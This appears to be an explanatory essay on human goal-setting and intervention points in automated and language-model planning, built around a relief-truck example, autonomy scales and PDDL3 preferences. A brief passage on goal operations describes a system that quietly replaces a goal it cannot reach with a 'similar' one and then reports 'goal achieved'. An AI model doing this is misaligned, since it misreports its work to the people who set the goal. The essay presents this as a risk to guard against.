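# Human goal-setting and intervention in partly autonomous AI planning

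## Where can a person step into machine planning, and to what degree?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal. Programs that do this are called planners, and some of them route vehicles or schedule the work of spacecraft. In the last few years, software agents built on large language models have also begun to plan tasks such as researching a question or repairing code. In most of these systems, a person sets the goal, and that person or another can correct the draft plan, hold back a step or cancel the plan.

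An intervention point is a place in planning or execution where a person can change what happens. The degree of control at that point is how the decision is divided between the person and the system. The phrase "a human oversees the system" leaves both almost entirely unspecified, because the human might only have written the goal or might be approving every move.

### The truck problem

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can take place, and effects, which hold afterwards.

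Suppose a relief truck at a depot has 10 units of fuel and cannot get more. Three villages need supplies, and the round trips to A, B and C use 4, 5 and 6 units respectively. Serving all three would take 15 units, so a person or the planner must choose which villages to serve.

A program can represent a state as the fuel left and the set of villages that have their supplies. The initial state is (10, none). The preconditions of the action "supply village v" are that v still lacks supplies and that the fuel left is at least the fuel needed for the trip to v. Its effect is to subtract the fuel needed and add v to the set. A goal is a condition on the final state, such as "at least two villages have supplies". A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. It is valid if the preconditions of a₁ hold in the initial state, the preconditions of each later action hold in the state the previous action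 produces, and the goal holds in the final state.

The problem is small enough to solve by hand. From the depot, the truck can go to any of the three villages. After A it has 6 units left, enough for either B or C. After B it has 5, enough for A but not C. After C it has 4, enough for A but not B. The truck can therefore reach only six states: nothing supplied, A alone, B alone, C alone, A with B (1 unit left) and A with C (0 left). No plan can serve all three villages, because B and C together would take 11 units.

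### Planners that search and planners that write

One family of planners automates the process worked through by hand in the last paragraph. The program starts from the initial state, applies every action whose preconditions hold, and repeats this from each resulting state until it reaches the goal or has nothing left to try. Practical planners also estimate how far each state is from the goal, so they can explore promising branches first.

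Because the search runs on an explicit model, its designers can prove properties of it. A sound planner returns only plans that are valid in the model. A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists and, in a finite problem like this, also establishes when none exists. With a suitable algorithm, the plan is also optimal. If asked for B and C, such a planner can prove after six states that the request is impossible. However, somebody has to write the model, and the search can grow very quickly. Thirty villages give over a billion combinations of supplied and unsupplied. On large problems, designers often give up the guarantee of an optimal plan, and sometimes completeness, for speed.

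All of these guarantees hold only within the model. Suppose a flood has closed the usual road and the trip to C now takes 7 units of fuel. The plan "A, then C" is still valid in the model on the depot's computer, but the truck runs out of fuel one unit short of home.

A language model instead writes its plan as text, piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. It compares fuel with cost at each step only if it writes out the arithmetic correctly or a developer adds a program to do the comparison. Current models will very likely solve the three-village problem correctly, but a correct plan isn't guaranteed, and this matters more as problems get longer and errors become harder to spot.

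The language model's advantage is breadth. The dispatcher can type "the bridge on the C road is out, and the clinic in B is low on insulin", and the model can use both facts even though nobody defined a variable for bridges or insulin. It can also propose actions that no modeller listed, such as borrowing fuel from the next depot, though that works only if the depot has any.

Developers can combine the two approaches. A separate checking program can simulate each step of a written plan against a formal model and reject the plan at the first broken precondition. The plans that pass are then as trustworthy as those of a sound search planner. However, the combination is still not complete. If the language model writes ten plans for B and C and the checker rejects them all, the dispatcher has no proof that an eleventh must fail. Developers can also have the language model translate a request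 into a formal problem and leave the solving to a search. The proof then covers the solution but not the translation, so the translation is the part most worth a person's review.

### Six places to step in

The earliest intervention point is the goal. If the dispatcher asks for all three villages, no plan qualifies, and a search planner can only return the problem to her. If she asks for at least two, four plans qualify (A then B, B then A, A then C, C then A), and the machine chooses between B and C, which is presumably the choice the villagers care about. If she asks for A and C, the machine chooses only the order. The number of qualifying plans is a crude measure of how much a person has delegated, but it works on a problem of this size.

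Constraints and preferences further narrow the choice of plans. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. For example, "Come home with at least 1 unit in the tank" rules out serving A and C, which would leave the tank empty. A preference is a condition that the plan should meet if possible, weighted by how much it matters. If the dispatcher enters the fuel reserve as a constraint and serving C as a preference, the truck goes to A and B. If she enters both as constraints and still wants to serve two villages, no plan is possible, even though her wishes haven't changed.

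A person can also step in while the search is running. If the planner begins to extend the branch that starts with B, someone watching can see that this branch will never reach C and tell the planner to start with A, after which both other villages can still be reached. Researchers call planning "mixed-initiative" when person and machine can each propose, change or reject parts of a plan. A search planner suits this well because its choices exist as separate branches that a screen can display. The choice between B and C inside a language model does not exist in this form. The dispatcher can ask the model for alternatives and it will write some, but nothing ensures that they reflect whatever shaped the first draft.

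The next point of intervention is plan approval, where a person accepts or rejects the whole plan before execution begins. The dispatcher reads "A, then C, 0 units left", remembers the flood and rejects the plan. Her review is useful only because she has information that the model lacks. Checking the addition would repeat work that a sound planner has already done. Experiments show that people in her position are less reliable at catching bad plans than one might hope.

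Action approval means that a person accepts or rejects one action just before the system carries it out. Its advantage is that the person can use information that wasn't available when the plan was submitted for approval. Suppose the truck returns from A and its fuel gauge reads 5 instead of the predicted 6 because the road was muddy. C is now out of reach, and B is still possible but would take all the remaining fuel. The weakness is that the person sees little of what follows from the action. "Drive to B" looks harmless as a first step because the trip is safe, uses half the tank and serves a village, but it also rules out C for good. A dispatcher who sees only that step will probably approve it, but she might not if she saw the full tree.

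The last intervention point is interruption, once an action is under way. The truck has served A and set off for C with 6 units of fuel. The dispatcher recalls it after it has used one unit. It uses another on the way back and returns with 4, which is too little to reach either C or B. If she had stopped the truck just before it left, it could still have supplied B. Interrupting an action does not restore the earlier state, and the same is true when a software agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

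For people to be able to interrupt a machine safely, engineers must also build in a safe state for it to stop in and a way to recover from that state. A truck that halts on a mountain road at the press of a button creates a new problem. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which space agencies and industry agree common rules, addresses this need in *Space segment operability* (2025), its standard for uncrewed spacecraft. The standard requires that both the spacecraft and the people on the ground be able to trigger a move to a predefined safe state. Safe mode must keep the radio link open, and the ground must direct the recovery from it.

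The order of the stops affects how long a person can intervene. If the truck goes to A first, she can still switch between B and C without any loss until the second departure, whereas going to C first fixes the choice at the first departure. Both plans serve the same villages and use the same amount of fuel, so minimising fuel does not favour either.

### In the loop, on the loop

People often classify human control by whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop." A person is in the loop if the system must wait at some point for their approval, and on the loop if the system proceeds by itself while they watch and can stop it. Plan approval and action approval put the dispatcher in the loop, while interruption puts her on it. If the phone line goes dead, the truck stays in the depot when she is in the loop but leaves when she is on it.

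The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify which decision a person is involved in. Within the same hour, a dispatcher can be in the loop for a truck's plan and on the loop for its driving.

Being on the loop is also a peculiar job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a review of research needs from the advisory body of the US national academies, noted that automation was creating more and more posts that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A veto also works only if it arrives in time. ECSS therefore bars designs that need ground control to react in less than a number of hours fixed for the mission, even when something has gone wrong. At such distances, human operators can't be relied on to veto an action quickly, so anything urgent must be handled on board.

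### Ten levels on one ladder

The best-known attempt to grade control more finely came from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how operators control remote vehicles, especially their manipulator arms and sensors, during underwater search and recovery. It also set out a scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Most later writers use the wording from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases that wording and applies it to the choice of villages.

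| Level | What the computer does | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The dispatcher works out the trips on paper |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every feasible set of villages |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows A with B and A with C |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows A with C; the dispatcher gives the orders herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The truck leaves once she accepts |
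| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The truck leaves in ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The truck leaves and she gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | She learns of the trip if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | She learns of the trip if the program selects it for reporting |
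| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the human | The truck comes and goes |

The boundary between levels 5 and 6 separates being in the loop from being on the loop, and that distinction alone justifies the ladder's long use. But a complete system is harder to place on it. Suppose the dispatcher asks for trips to two villages. The planner, on a computer in the depot, shows her one plan, A then C. Nothing moves until she accepts, and if she declines, she can type a reason and the planner searches again. Once she accepts, the driverless truck makes both trips by itself and sends her a message after each. She can recall it at any time.

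This system is at level 5 for choosing the plan and at level 7 for each trip, where it acts and then reports. Her recall button has no level, because the only veto on the ladder comes before the action. Setting the goal has no level either, because the ladder starts after somebody has decided what the job is. The ten rungs also measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, 5 and 6 in whether the human's silence counts as consent, and 7 to 9 in what the human hears afterwards. A truck that allows ten minutes for a veto and then never reports back would be at level 6 for consent and at level 8 or 9 for reporting.

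### Four stages in place of one ladder

Parasuraman and colleagues partly fixed this by dividing what automation does into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system is described by a profile of levels instead of a single number. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do, although designers tend to assume it only gives people less to do.

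The depot system's degree of automation varies by stage. Information acquisition is half manual, because the system reads the fuel gauge automatically but the dispatcher has to type in the state of the roads. Analysis, which works out which trips are possible with the available fuel, is fully automatic. Selection is partly automatic, because the dispatcher must accept the plan. Execution is almost fully automatic. This profile is much more useful than "level 5" because it shows that the likely error in the flood was in the first stage, where a tired dispatcher forgot to update the road data, while her formal power was in the third, selection.

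The four stages still don't include setting the goal. They also don't account for when a person makes a choice. Choosing a village before departure and choosing one after the trip to A fall into the same stage, although one of the two remaining options may be gone after that trip.

### Who decides, or where?

ECSS distinguishes four levels for executing normal spacecraft mission operations. At E1, operators on the ground control the spacecraft in real time, and it has only a limited ability to keep itself safe. At E2, it carries out operations that operators have planned and loaded into an on-board schedule. At E3, it adapts by starting stored procedures in response to events. At E4, it receives goals and re-plans on board.

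The depot's truck is an E2 machine because it drives a list of trips that came from the depot. With a stored rule such as "if the tank holds less than 6 after A, go to B", it would be E3. With the planner installed in the cab, it would be E4, although the program and the dispatcher's influence over the plan might not change. The E levels grade whether decisions are made on board or on the ground, regardless of whether a person or a program makes them. If a fully automatic planner in the control centre uploaded a schedule that no human read, the spacecraft would still count as E2.

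The standard's E levels apply only to normal operations. Data storage has a separate scale. At D1 the craft stores essential data after an outage or a failure, and at D2 it stores all mission data and no longer depends on the ground being available. Fault handling has its own long chapter. At every level, the ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on and off. In normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay disabled until the ground enables it again, even if the craft changes mode. The list of these switches is a better guide than the E level to how much control people have over a spacecraft.

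### Five roles for the user

The most developed autonomy scale for agents built on language models, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names each of its five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and distinguishes this from what it calls agency, the capacity to act at all. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy, while the reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

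The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, using five versions of an agent that differ only in autonomy. Each version has the same model, tools and computer, and receives the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

When the user is an operator, she does the long-term planning and the agent helps on demand, suggesting search terms or completing code. When she is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that she edits directly. They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any moment. A consultant can comment on the plan for the agent to revise, but can't edit it directly. She can also pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit its work or take over. An approver sees the plan for information only. The agent contacts her when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a step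 that she marked in advance as needing her consent. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

This scale is more useful to a designer than the older ones because every level comes with controls: edit, take over, comment, pause, consent, switch off. Its labels can still mislead. The depot's dispatcher is a consultant in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, because she can send a plan back with a reason and get a new one. She is an approver in the everyday sense, since she approves the plan, but in the scheme an approver is one level higher in autonomy. Her level changes once the truck leaves the yard, because she then has only messages and a recall button and is close to being an observer.

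The scheme defines a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, and that can be another AI agent. Level 4, where the user acts as approver, therefore does not guarantee that a person signs off on the important steps.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest using the levels in "autonomy certificates", digital documents that fix the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical make-up and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise. A new tool or environment would require a renewal. Other developers could read the certificate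 before connecting their own agents. They could see, for instance, that a system made up entirely of level 1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for instructions.

The test outlined for assigning a level is the weak part. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts the benchmark tasks without help. If it reaches a set success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. This measures the least help with which an agent succeeds, but the certificate is supposed to limit how far the agent goes alone. Suppose a truck planner never asks for help and strands the truck on every third run. It would fail the unassisted round but might pass once a human vetoed its worst plans, so the evaluators would place it at level 4. On the road, where nobody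 would ask a human to veto its plans, it would behave like level 5. The essay's premise that autonomy is separate from capability supports a test that observes what the agent does when help is available and it has not asked for any.

### Is a single level worth having?

The depot system now has ratings of level 5, level 7 and E2, a four-part profile, and a classification in which the person moves from consultant to observer. None of these is wrong, because they grade different things. Several also change over the course of the same morning. Critics take this as a reason to abandon such grading altogether.

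The bluntest criticism of levels of autonomy came from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense. The Board thought that the armed forces used too little autonomy, as FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reported, but its own report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". In the Board's view, levels focus attention on the computer, when the difficult part of the design is the collaboration between computer and operator. The Board preferred to describe autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, carried this definition into the department's later planning.

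The Board proposed a framework with three facets instead of levels. It covers how people and machines share the thinking at each echelon of command, how that sharing changes between phases of a mission, and which trade-offs the design makes. At the depot, the relief coordinator who decides which villages count is at a different echelon from the dispatcher who accepts a route. People and machines divide the work differently before departure and on the road. Choosing A with C uses all the fuel, while choosing A with B keeps one unit for surprises, and someone should make that trade-off between efficiency and resilience knowingly.

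*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that autonomy is not one quantity, so no single scale can rank systems by it. The paper separates at least two senses of the word: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A truck that follows a fixed list through a valley without phone reception is self-sufficient but has no self-directedness. The planner in the depot is free to choose any route, but it could not fill a tank. To rank both on one scale, somebody has to decide which kind of independence counts for more, and the resulting scale does not show that decision.

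Researchers also dispute whether level models help designers predict how operators will behave, as they are supposed to. The human-factors researcher David Kaber questioned the evidence in a journal article, and several colleagues replied. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism, saying that models built on the stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that too much of the research relies on constrained, artificial tasks. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, even Sheridan, an author of two of these scales, doubted in his reply that anyone could make a science of dividing functions between humans and automation. He expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

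Levels of autonomy can be useful without being scientific, because they let people who build, buy and regulate machines communicate without lengthy descriptions. The Society of Automotive Engineers' numbered levels of driving automation serve this purpose for cars. One stated purpose of the ECSS standard is to help suppliers prepare proposals when an agency invites bids. If the invitation specifies "E3", every bidder knows that the spacecraft must react to events by itself but need not re-plan, and the detailed requirements behind the label supply the rest. Certificates for agents would meet a similar need, since a developer who connects her agent to a stranger's agent cannot interview its designers.

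Autonomy levels are useful in a tender because both sides can look up the requirements behind each label, but they don't measure danger. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of one agent that can earn money entirely alone and another that can do so after a single click of approval. The two agents are at different levels but pose about the same risk, so a regulator who banned the first and allowed the second would be regulating the approval step rather than the risk.

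The criticism by the Defense Science Board and by Bradshaw and his colleagues therefore applies to levels that describe a whole system, and mostly not to levels that describe one function at one moment. "Level 5" alone describes the depot's truck poorly, but a decent description would be "Level 5 for the choice of villages, before departure; level 7 for each trip; recall possible at any time, with fuel to get home." The dispatcher could check every clause of it against the machine.

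## How does a person give a planner its goals?

A plan either meets a goal such as "at least two villages have supplies" or it doesn't. The dispatcher usually has preferences as well. She would rather supply C than B and would like some fuel left at the end, but she would give up either wish to supply A. A search planner can use these preferences only if someone writes them in a formal language.

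Many research planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file describes the actions possible in a certain kind of world, such as truck trips between a depot and villages. The problem file specifies one initial state and one goal.

### Required goals, constraints and preferences

Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended the language for a competition in which research groups run their planners on the same problems. Earlier rounds had focused mainly on computing time, and Gerevini and Long wanted plan quality to count for more, particularly in problems where no plan can achieve every goal. They called required goals and constraints "strong" and preferences "soft".

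Until PDDL3, a goal was a condition on the final state. PDDL3 also allows conditions on the trajectory, the sequence of states that a plan passes through. "Always φ" means that φ holds in every state, so the dispatcher's fuel reserve becomes "always at least 1 unit of fuel". "Within t, φ" sets a deadline. "Sometime-before φ ψ" means that if φ ever holds, ψ must have held in an earlier state. The dispatcher can use it to require that supplies reach B before any reach A.

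All of these conditions refer to states. "Keep off the C road" is an instruction about an action, and the dispatcher can't express it unless a modeller adds a fact such as "the truck is on the C road" to the states. Gerevini and Long saw the value of constraints on actions but left them out of this version.

A constraint can go in either the domain file or the problem file. The domain file suits legal rules and operating procedures, which must hold in every plan even though they are not physical limits. The planner treats them as part of the goal in each new problem. If the relief agency's domain file bans driving after dark, the ban applies to every plan a dispatcher makes with that file, even if the dispatcher has never read it.

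Preferences work differently. When a planner checks whether a plan is valid, it counts every preference as satisfied. Preferences matter only when it ranks the valid plans, using a formula called the plan metric. In the simplest case, the metric of a plan π is

M(π) = w₁·v₁(π) + w₂·v₂(π) + … + wₙ·vₙ(π),

where vᵢ(π) is 1 if the plan violates preference i and 0 if it satisfies it, and wᵢ is the penalty for a violation. The planner looks for the valid plan with the lowest total. The metric can also include terms for time or fuel.

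Suppose the relief agency values supplies in A, B and C at 10, 8 and 9. In PDDL3, the goal and the metric are:

```
(:goal (and (preference pA (supplied A))
            (preference pB (supplied B))
            (preference pC (supplied C))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 10 (is-violated pA))
                     (* 8 (is-violated pB))
                     (* 9 (is-violated pC))))
```

The three values add up to 27, so the value of a plan is V(π) = 27 − M(π), the sum for the villages that it serves. The truck can reach six sets of villages:

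| Villages with supplies | Fuel used | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 17 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 19 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| A and B | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| A and C | 10 | 8 | 19 |

The planner therefore serves A and C.

### How weights go wrong

Small differences in wording can greatly change the result. Gerevini and Long give the example of tourists who should all visit Paris. A single preference, "every tourist visits Paris", adds one penalty to a plan no matter how many tourists miss the city, whereas a separate preference for each tourist adds a penalty for each one who misses it. In the depot example, no plan can supply all three villages, so every plan would violate the single preference "all villages have supplies" and get the same penalty. Leaving the truck in the yard would then score as well as serving A and C.

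PDDL3 also doesn't measure how badly a plan violates a preference. If the preference is for a truck to come home with 1 unit, coming home with 0.9 units counts as the same violation as coming home empty. A preference without a name automatically gets a weight of 1, which is small compared with weights of 8, 9 and 10.

Even correctly written weights can surprise the person who chose them. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, a worker has three jobs to finish. The worker would also like to take a coffee break, preferably when everyone else does, and to review a paper, which matters less. Getting home at a reasonable time matters more than the review or a sociable break. The metric adds a penalty of 5 for each hour of work, 4 for missing the sociable break, 2 for having no break at all and 1 for leaving the review undone.

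A plan that takes 4 hours, with no break and no review, scores 20 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 27. One that takes 6 hours, with the review and a solitary coffee, scores 30 + 4 = 34. One that takes 8 hours and satisfies all three wishes scores 40. The lowest score wins, so the planner chooses the four-hour plan. The three wishes together are worth 7 points, or 1 hour and 24 minutes of work, so any plan that needs more extra time than that loses even if it satisfies all of them. The worker said only that getting home mattered more, but the metric also requires stating how many minutes a coffee is worth, which most people have never had to work out.

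Gerevini and Long acknowledge that weights can be hard to set. To make a preference outrank any saving of time, its weight must exceed the largest possible saving, which the person setting it may have no way of knowing. They suggest minimising v(π) + (1 − 1/T), where T is the total time. If T is at least 1, the term in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so no saving of time can make up for a violation, and time only breaks ties. The method can fail if the unit of time makes T less than 1. A half-hour plan measured in hours has T = 0.5, which makes the term −1, so a quick plan can win despite violating the preference.

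### What an instruction costs

Now suppose the dispatcher insists that B get supplies. She moves "B has supplies" from the preferences to the required goals, and the planner searches again. The best plan now serves A and B, uses 9 units of fuel and has a value of 18, which is 1 less than the previous plan's.

In general, let V* be the highest value that any valid plan reaches, and V*(I) the highest value among the valid plans that also obey an instruction I. Then

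cost(I) = V* − V*(I).

The cost is never negative, because an instruction can only remove available plans. Requiring C has a cost of 0, because the planner would have served C anyway. Leaving out A has a cost of 10, because the best remaining plan serves C alone. Requiring a reserve of 1 unit has a cost of 1, and so does requiring both the reserve and B, because the plan for A and B satisfies both requirements. The cost of combined instructions therefore may not equal the sum of their separate costs. The cost of requiring both B and C is undefined, because no valid plan serves both.

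An interface should show this number because the dispatcher often knows something that the weights leave out. Suppose the agency valued B at 8 before anyone there knew that its clinic was low on insulin. By the agency's weights, insisting on B lowers the plan's value by 1, so she should insist if B is really worth more than 9. The insulin shortage very likely makes it worth that much. Her dislike of the road would justify leaving out A only if avoiding it were worth more than 10. Without the figures, the two orders look alike on her screen, since each is one line long and produces a valid plan.

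It is also useful for her to know when her order makes no difference. Suppose she has required C, and the truck comes back from A with 5 units instead of 6, so the planner reports that no plan exists. If she had seen that her order made no difference, she could have withdrawn it, and the planner would have sent the truck to B.

The number depends on the metric used to score the plans. If each unit of fuel also counted 1 point against a plan, A with B and A with C would tie at 9, and insisting on B would not lower the score. The number is also accurate only if the planner finds the best plan both before and after the instruction. A planner that stops at the first decent plan might return A with B both times, showing a loss of 0 points when the true loss is 1.

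### Choosing goals in rounds

Few people can write down good weights before they have seen what the weights exclude. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presents a tool for working them out gradually. The user chooses which goals the next plan must meet, looks at the plan, asks questions about it and chooses again. To answer the questions, the tool computes minimal sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, meaning that removing any one goal makes the rest achievable. In the depot example, the only such set is villages B and C. No plan can serve all three villages either, but that set isn't minimal, because B and C conflict even without A.

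*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) adds a language model so that the user can discuss such conflicts. Its planner also computes corrections, which are minimal sets of goals to give up to make the rest achievable. A dispatcher who asks for all three villages can then learn that giving up B, at a loss of 8, or C, at a loss of 9, would make a plan possible, rather than only that no plan exists.

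These calculations take a long time, so the developers computed all conflicts and corrections before the user study, which meant they had to fix the list of goals. They also gave each goal a utility, as a stand-in for what a user would care about, so that every participant faced the same problem and could be scored by the highest utility they reached. In a sample run, the plans reached 16 out of a possible 18. This set-up is a fair test of whether people find good combinations of goals, but it doesn't test whether they could have supplied sensible utilities themselves or noticed that a goal was missing. Participants could not create goals, so they could not have added one in response to the dispatcher's news about the insulin.

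### Moving the goals instead of steering the search

People can also influence a planner by taking part in its search. For example, a planner that chains backward starts from the goal "C has supplies", infers a trip to C, and then infers that the truck must have 6 units of fuel when it leaves. A user needs to understand these steps to steer the search.

In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, Cox and Zhang (2007) proposed an interface that presents planning as adjusting goals. The user places goals on a visual representation of the domain, assigns resources to them, and changes them along various dimensions until the available resources are enough to achieve them. She can also change the structure of earlier plans. She doesn't need to understand any search the program does to produce a plan.

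Suppose the dispatcher wants supplies to reach people from both B and C, which would take 11 units. People from B could collect their boxes at a crossroads on the B road, a round trip of 4 units from the depot. She drags the goal for B back to the crossroads. The two trips now take 10 units, so a plan exists. She solved the problem using what she knows about the villagers of B, without examining the planner's search.

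When Cox and Zhang compared users' performance under the two models, many users did better when they manipulated goals than when they worked with search. That fits the example, since a dispatcher is an expert in villages and roads, not preconditions. It also suggests that the advantage should grow with the size of the problem, because a screen can show thirty goals but not a billion combinations. Some people, however, may work as well or better with search. The study also compared only two ways of using a planner, so it doesn't show whether either group made better plans than the planner would have made alone.

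People without programming training usually program a robot by listing its actions. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) instead let them choose conditions that should hold afterwards, such as a certain object being in a certain room, and a planner works out the steps. The user doesn't have to specify the robot's route. But if the route matters, for example because a patient is asleep in the corridor, she has to remember to add a constraint, which she wouldn't need if she had listed the actions herself.

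### When the system forms its own goals

In the methods described so far, every goal comes from a person. In goal-driven autonomy, the system also forms goals while it is running. It detects a discrepancy between its model's predictions and its sensor readings, looks for an explanation, forms a goal that responds to the explanation, and ranks that goal against the goals it already has.

Take the truck that returns from A with 5 units of fuel where the model predicted 6. The dispatcher could have a say at every step:

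| Step | The system | She can propose | She can veto | She can rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Flags the missing unit | A problem that no sensor covers, such as a flooded road | An alarm about a trivial difference | Which discrepancies to examine first |
| Explain | Lists mud, a leak and a faulty gauge | A cause missing from the list | A cause she knows to be false | The causes by likelihood |
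| Form a goal | Suggests "the tank is repaired" | A different goal, such as "a mechanic has checked the gauge" | The repair | A quick check above a full repair |
| Rank | Weighs the repair against supplies for B | A value for the repair | Any ranking that displaces a required goal | B above the repair, or below it |

The dispatcher's say over the explanation probably matters most. If mud on the A road used up the extra unit of fuel, the remaining 5 are enough for B, and the day's value is 18. If the gauge reads one unit too low, the truck really has 6 and can still reach C, and the day's value is 19. If the tank loses a unit on every trip, the truck would run dry on its way back from B, so it should stay in the yard. A dispatcher who sees only the proposed goal, "the tank is repaired", can't tell which explanation produced it. If the driver has just told her about the mud, she could say in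 one sentence which explanation is right, provided the system shows her its own before it acts.

A system may also alter the goals people gave it. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox et al., 2017) treats this as one of several operations on goals, alongside forming, selecting, monitoring and delegating them. When events put a goal out of reach, the paper's agent transforms it into a similar goal it can achieve. Cox and colleagues implemented this transformation both inside a planner and at a higher level that oversees the agent's reasoning, and found that it improved performance in a domain with limited resources.

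In the truck problem, the boxes would again go to the crossroads, but this time the program would change the goal. Whether the new goal is "similar" to the old one depends on who needs the boxes. Boxes at the crossroads are nearly as good as boxes in B for people who can walk there, but useless to a patient who can't leave the clinic. If the system then reports "goal achieved", that is true only of the new goal, not the one the dispatcher set. A person should be able to veto such a change beforehand, and the system should report the original goal next to the new one.

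An agent also needs to filter people's requests before acting on them. Myers and Yorke-Smith (2005), in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent*, assume that the tasks a user delegates may be inconsistent with each other, infeasible or both. For example, "serve A first" and "serve B first" are inconsistent, while serving both B and C is infeasible. Their agent therefore decides which tasks to adopt as goals and when to revise its commitments. The user can guide it with what the paper calls advice, meaning instructions and preferences about how the agent carries out and manages its tasks. A rule such as "never drop a village without asking me" would be advice, and it would also apply to the dispatcher's future requests.

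### Goals in ordinary language

A dispatcher who works with a language-model agent can type "get supplies to two of the villages today, and try not to run the tank dry" instead of using files and weights. Her sentence doesn't specify which two villages she means, or whether the fuel reserve is a constraint or a weighted preference.

A search planner can't start until somebody has settled these questions. A language model can write a plan immediately, and it may not state which interpretation it used, so the dispatcher may not discover that there was a choice until the truck returns empty.

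Requests like the dispatcher's seem to be normal. *DuetUI* (2025), which describes a system where a person and an agent build a task's interface together, began with a formative study of how people work with such agents. Participants' requests were frequently underspecified and mixed the task with the screen they expected to see. One participant wanted to look for travel guides on social media, bookmark some posts and then summarise a rough plan. Participants' goals also took shape during the interaction. A formative study is meant to guide a design, so it is a poor basis for estimating how common these behaviours are. Still, if the dispatcher forms part of her goal only when she sees the first plan, asking her for a longer first message won't help much.

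Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026), in *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, see more value in stating goals early. They use meetings as a test case to argue that working on the goal at the start brings disproportionate benefits later, for both people and agents, and that software should store goals as explicit objects that guide the rest of the work. The two positions are compatible if the user can edit the stored goal. In an ordinary chat, the goal is scattered over many messages. When the dispatcher writes "actually, C matters more" in her ninth message, she can't see whether the fuel reserve from her second still applies. A separate panel showing the goal would let her check. Their case for such panels is still mainly a design argument.

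People who use coding agents often write the instructions that apply to every task in a file, which the agent loads at the start of each session. The file might require the agent to run the tests before it finishes, or forbid it to touch the customer database. These instructions play the same role as the constraints in a PDDL domain file, but they are enforced much less strictly, because a language model's plan can violate them unless a separate program checks it. The file also usually has no weights to show how important each instruction is, so if it requires full tests and the user demands a fix within five minutes, the model has to resolve the conflict itself. Developers also find it difficult to decide how much to specify.

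The agent can also ask the dispatcher questions, such as "If the truck can reach only one of B and C, which should it be?" Either answer cuts the four possible plans for two villages down to two. A general question like "Do you have any other requirements?" is less useful because it relies on her to remember what she left out. Every question takes up her time, so it is worth asking only if the answer could improve the plan enough to justify the interruption.

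Questions also can't uncover a requirement that neither side realizes needs stating. For example, insulin has to stay cold, but the dispatcher has packed it in a cool box for years and no longer thinks of this as an instruction. If the agent treats all supplies as ordinary boxes, neither of them has a reason to bring up refrigeration.

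## How can a person steer a planner while it builds the plan?

One reason to let people work on a plan while the planner is still building it is that they may notice requirements they hadn't thought to state. For example, a dispatcher who never thought to mention that insulin needs refrigeration may spot the problem when a half-built plan puts it on the afternoon trip. NASA used a system that let people work this way to plan the daily activities of two robots on Mars.

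### A new plan every Martian day

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. Every Martian day, the ground staff had to prepare a new plan for each rover. They had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on scientific aims and produce the commands. The mission encouraged its scientists to request more observations than a rover could make, so somebody then had to decide which ones to cut. It did this because only rough estimates of the rover's resources existed when the scientists made their requests, and a short list might have left some resources unused.

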